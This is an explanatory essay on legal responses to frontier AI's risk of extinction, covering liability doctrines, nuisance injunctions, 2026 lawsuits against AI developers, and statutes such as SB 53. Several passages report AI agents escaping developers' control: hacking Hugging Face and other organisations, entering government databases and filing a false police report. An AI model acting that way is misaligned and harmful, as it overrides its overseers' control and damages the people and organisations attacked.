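Even if the developers did all this properly, and everyone on Earth had an enforceable right to a dividend and to any medicines AI discovered, people still couldn't refuse the risk. But the benefits would still seem to count as compensation, rather than only a gift, as long as they left people no worse off. The man whose field becomes a road can likewise be compensated without having consented.

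If nobody can turn down the risk, though, developers have to guess what the benefits are worth to each person, and they have an interest in guessing high. If a slower and safer programme would have found the same medicines anyway, developers can count as compensation only the years by which people get them sooner.

A developer with $80 billion to spend could send everyone $10 or fund safety research. If the research cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would be worth $10,000 to each person, using the same value of life as in the plant example.

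## What can the law do about an imposed risk before harm occurs?

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. The law can therefore protect people from that risk only in advance, but tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, mostly acts after harm has occurred.

In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, could not recover damages for his fear of cancer because he had no symptoms. His employer, a railway, had exposed him to asbestos for about an hour a day over three years. His experts thought this had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his chance of dying of cancer.

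There are decent reasons for this rule. Almost everyone has breathed something slightly dangerous, and if they could all sue, the money might run out before people with cancer got any. The threat of later damages also gives companies a reason to be careful now, though it does little to deter them from risking extinction.

Criminal law can apply before anyone is harmed. Police may arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody, and many American states make it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death. To convict an AI developer, though, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the work was reckless, which would be hard when experts disagree so much about the danger.

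### Assumption of risk

In the 1920s James Murphy went to Coney Island and tried the Flopper, a moving belt that threw people off their feet. He had watched others fall before he got on. He fell too, broke his kneecap and sued. New York's highest court ruled against him in 1929, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that timid people could stay at home.

Lawyers call this doctrine assumption of risk. A person who knows about a danger and voluntarily accepts it cannot sue if it injures him. The doctrine does not stop bystanders from suing. If the Flopper had thrown a loose plank onto the boardwalk, a passer-by could have sued, however many customers had accepted the risk.

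Courts also ask whether the person had a real choice. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital patient's waiver of his right to sue for negligence, because a patient who needed treatment was in no position to bargain. Under the second Restatement of Torts, people do not accept a risk voluntarily if the defendant's wrongdoing has left them no reasonable alternative.

A woman who lets an AI agent manage her files after reading a clear warning may have assumed the risk that it will delete them, but she has not thereby assumed the risk that the same company will later build a superintelligence that kills her.

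People do not gain a legal claim merely because they did not consent to a risk, though consent can defeat a claim they would otherwise have. Under the Hand formula, a plant owner who takes every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent owes nothing to the families of neighbours the plant kills.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability can help those families. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not personally been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The Restatement lists six factors for identifying them, and lawyers could argue about frontier AI under each one:

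| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Some developers' own staff put the chance of extinction at 10% or more | Others put it near zero |
| Harm likely to be great | The worst case would kill everyone | Most AI accidents so far have been much smaller |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody has a proven way to control superintelligence | Better security might prevent many accidents |
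| Not in common use | Only a few companies train frontier systems | Hundreds of millions of people use them |
| Unsuitable location | Nowhere is far enough away | Moving the data centre would not reduce the risk |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | No product is worth a large risk of extinction | AI may produce new medicines |

A court does not need to find all six factors to call an activity abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement's commentary, an activity can also qualify when an accident is fairly unlikely, provided the accident would be as bad as a nuclear explosion.

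Whether strict liability applies would depend largely on whether careful developers can remove the danger. In 1990 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical through Chicago in a railway tank car that leaked. He reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. By this reasoning, if decent security would have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face, OpenAI should be liable only if it was negligent.

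A developer would find it harder to argue against strict liability for superintelligence, because it would have to show that reasonable care is enough to control such a system, and employees such as Hubinger say that nobody yet has a plan for doing so. Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also thinks courts should treat some AI development as abnormally dangerous. That seems right for any system whose developers think it might kill everyone. But even under strict liability, a company pays only after harm occurs, and only if it has the money.

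### Injunctions against a public nuisance

People who want to prevent harm need an injunction, a court order requiring someone to stop an activity or change how they do it. Courts sometimes grant one against a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe roads.

Judges have traditionally wanted strong evidence that harm will happen before they stop a risky activity. In 1893 an English judge refused to stop Manchester from building a smallpox hospital, because its opponents had not shown a strong probability that it would spread the disease. But in 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a toxic waste dump above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste, although the waste had not yet poisoned anyone in the neighboring village.

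Justice Howard Ryan added in the Illinois case that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before a court steps in. By that rule, a judge who would stop a factory only if it were likely to ruin a stream could stop an AI project with a 10% risk of causing extinction, or a far lower risk. This is much more sensible than requiring the same probability for every harm. A judge could instead let a nuisance continue if the defendant pays damages, as New York's court did in *Boomer*, but damages would be no use against extinction.

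Private citizens who sue over a public nuisance usually have to show a special injury, different in kind from what everyone else suffers. A fisherman can sue over a polluted bay because he loses his livelihood, but a man who liked swimming there usually can't. Extinction would kill everyone, so hardly anyone could claim a special injury from it. Attorneys general do not face this problem, because they sue on the public's behalf.

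### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already heard cases about risks to the whole world. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to start. They feared that it might create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth.

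Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. She acknowledged that the debate concerned people other than physicists, but the plaintiffs had relied on an American law about environmental reviews of major federal projects. That law did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it.

Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, this time because he lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The appeal judges said that Wagner had only a speculative fear. They added that, since the machine was in Europe, an American environmental report would not have prevented it from destroying the Earth. By the time they ruled, it had been producing high-energy collisions for nearly five months, so a victory would have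 come too late to prevent the first of them.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in February 2010 from a woman who wanted the German government to use its influence at CERN. The judges held that the size of the feared damage, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. This requirement is fair because otherwise anyone could stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster.

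Still, the judges could not check the physics themselves, and nearly everyone who could was a physicist with some interest in seeing the collider run. The American law professor Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that judges in such cases should examine the experts rather than the physics. They could ask who stood to gain, how new the theory was and whether earlier safety arguments had turned out to be wrong.

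Johnson's approach suits the AI cases well. CERN said its machine was safe and could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years. AI developers have no such evidence, and several of their own employees say the work is extremely dangerous. A judge who knows nothing about machine learning can at least ask why they say so. American AI companies are also within reach of American courts, unlike CERN.

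### The 2025 Hawaii suit

A Hawaii resident sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025 and described the case in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He wanted a temporary order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed, such as spending 20% of its computing resources on safety research. According to Today Headline's republished version of his article, he alleged a defective product, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance.

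OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff answered that Congress and the president had done nothing to regulate it. An order limited to Hawaii would have barely reduced the risk of extinction, since a system that escaped control in California could still kill people in Hawaii. The outcome of the case is unclear.

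### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence from building or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. The nonprofits also want the court to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

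They make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Its central argument is roughly this:

1. The law forbids unlawful business practices, including practices that break some other law.
2. Creating a public nuisance breaks California law.
3. Companies create a public nuisance when they develop AI systems that they can't control and that could cause a catastrophe.
4. So a court can order them to stop before the catastrophe happens.

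The nonprofits also rely on the state's policy of promoting safe AI and its ban on unauthorised access to computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

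Suing under the Unfair Competition Law should help the nonprofits avoid the special-injury rule, but they still have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so standing may be less of a problem for them than it was for Wagner.

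Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would be created in the meantime. The remark is poor evidence because he was probably joking, as even the Hawaii plaintiff admitted. The complaint also quotes Amodei's 25% figure, which was not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

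The allegations about past behaviour are more useful to a court. In a press release published by Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the nonprofits say that AI agents hacked companies, got into government databases and submitted a false police report, all without human control. Athrappully adds that the nonprofits cite a California law that prevents developers from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

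According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a reply and no court had ruled by 13 November. The companies will probably argue that the feared harm is speculative and that their products' benefits outweigh it. California judges can also decline a case under this law if it would require them to make complex economic policy, as freezing five of the world's most valuable AI businesses surely would.

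A freeze would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would have to decide whether, for example, a new model that is better at chemistry but worse at poetry is "more capable". It also would not bind developers in China. But the request does fit the danger that Coxon and Hubinger describe, which comes from later systems.

Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says the freeze should last until AI is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". The say is close to what procedural egalitarians want, and the stake is close to what supporters of compensation want. A court could impose the freeze, but it could not easily give Americans a say or a stake.

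### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks.

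Bonta is not asking for a freeze. He wants OpenAI to monitor its systems and test them in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* explains. He also wants it to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant,

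which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, and the orders and lost profits would matter far more.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made extensive efforts to understand and fix it. Other companies' failures may justify suing them too, but they don't make OpenAI's testing safe.

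Bonta has a better chance than the nonprofits of getting an order. He is suing over something that has already happened, doesn't have to show a special injury, and wants improvements that a judge could supervise. But he argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and that argument would allow development to continue without the public's consent if the testing were safe enough.

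### Florida and the eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, mainly over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including to children. On 28 September he asked the judge for a temporary order barring the development of any new model without independent safeguards and approval.

Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Altman had called for the industry to slow down. Uthmeier therefore called his motion a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the order against them, as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

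That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry. Someone can support higher taxes for everyone without offering to be the only person who pays them. Pusateri also pointed out that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. But OpenAI can end that pause on its own, while Uthmeier's order would require someone outside the company to agree.

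OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. According to Tom's Hardware, a Florida court probably could not control model development elsewhere, because the consumer law that Uthmeier cites allows injunctions within the state. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

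On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI in state courts. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged users to harm themselves and helped people plan violence. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says the states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that nobody has proved the allegations in court.

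The request about self-improving models is a small part of these suits but may be the most demanding. If Hubinger is right that no plan for alignment exists, OpenAI could not meet the condition and would have to stop. But if a judge accepted a few reassuring tests, the condition would barely restrict OpenAI.

### Can developers agree to slow down?

One company can gain little by stopping alone, so developers might prefer to stop together, but that brings a different legal risk under antitrust law. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI progress at the expense of paying customers. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge in California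 refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. That ruling was procedural and does not establish that any pact existed.

Antitrust law exists partly because competitors often claim that their agreements serve the public. But it would be absurd for the law to let companies race towards a 10% risk of extinction while stopping them from agreeing to avoid it. Congress could solve this by ordering a slowdown or exempting genuine safety agreements from antitrust law.

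### Permission with conditions

Legislators can also regulate developers before anyone sues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must usually report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

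SB 53 makes some corporate promises enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). But each company writes its own plan and can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change. SB 53 therefore protects the public less than a fixed standard would, and it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to halt development.

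New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final version dropped this ban. Illinois' SB 315 is another state attempt to regulate frontier developers.

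Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act has limits before a model is released. According to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

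The laws in California, New York and the EU do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require developers to get consent from the people they put at risk. The EU does generally require informed consent in a much less dangerous situation, when a company tests certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in the real world before selling them. Participants may withdraw at any time.

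Legislators can set a maximum probability of harm. Dutch law generally forbids new homes where a hazardous site would give someone who stayed there all year more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed in an accident. The plant's neighbours face ten times that limit. A similar limit for AI would be much harder to enforce, because nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. But a law could still refuse permission unless the developer showed that the risk was below the limit.

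### Duties to protect life

Human rights law requires governments to act even when a private company creates the danger. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that governments must regulate and supervise dangerous activities and inform the people at risk.

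The court addressed uncertainty more directly in January 2025, when it ruled against Italy for failing for decades to deal with toxic waste that criminals had dumped and burned near Naples. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had made each of them ill, because the danger was serious and real enough to require protection. A European who thought her government was ignoring the danger from AI could cite this case, but she would need better evidence than a range of guesses.

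These duties are much weaker than a right to refuse. Turkey could have met its obligations by venting the gas or moving the residents, without asking whether they accepted the risk. The judgments also came after people had died or spent years beside the waste. The European court can order a government to take urgent interim measures, but it declined in August 2008 when opponents of the collider argued that the machine threatened their right to life.

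The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, is outside that court's jurisdiction. It has ratified a United Nations treaty that protects the right to life, but on the understanding that people cannot rely on the treaty directly in American courts.

### Harm across borders

A Kenyan farmer's government might complain on his behalf. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. A tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered compensation and controls on the smelter. In 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states have a duty to take proper care to prevent significant environmental harm, including harm that private companies cause.

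The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody could provide for a future catastrophe. The United Nations' International Law Commission drafted a more suitable rule in 2001. Its articles on preventing harm across borders cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as those that will probably do significant damage. A government should assess such an activity before authorising it, notify the states it might affect and consult them about precautions.

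If the states can't agree, the government may still go ahead, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. Kenya would therefore have a right to a hearing but no veto. The articles are not a treaty, and they deal with physical consequences such as pollution and explosions, so American officials could dispute whether they cover AI.

Kenya would also struggle to find a court to hear its case. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general agreement in the 1980s, so it could refuse to be a defendant.
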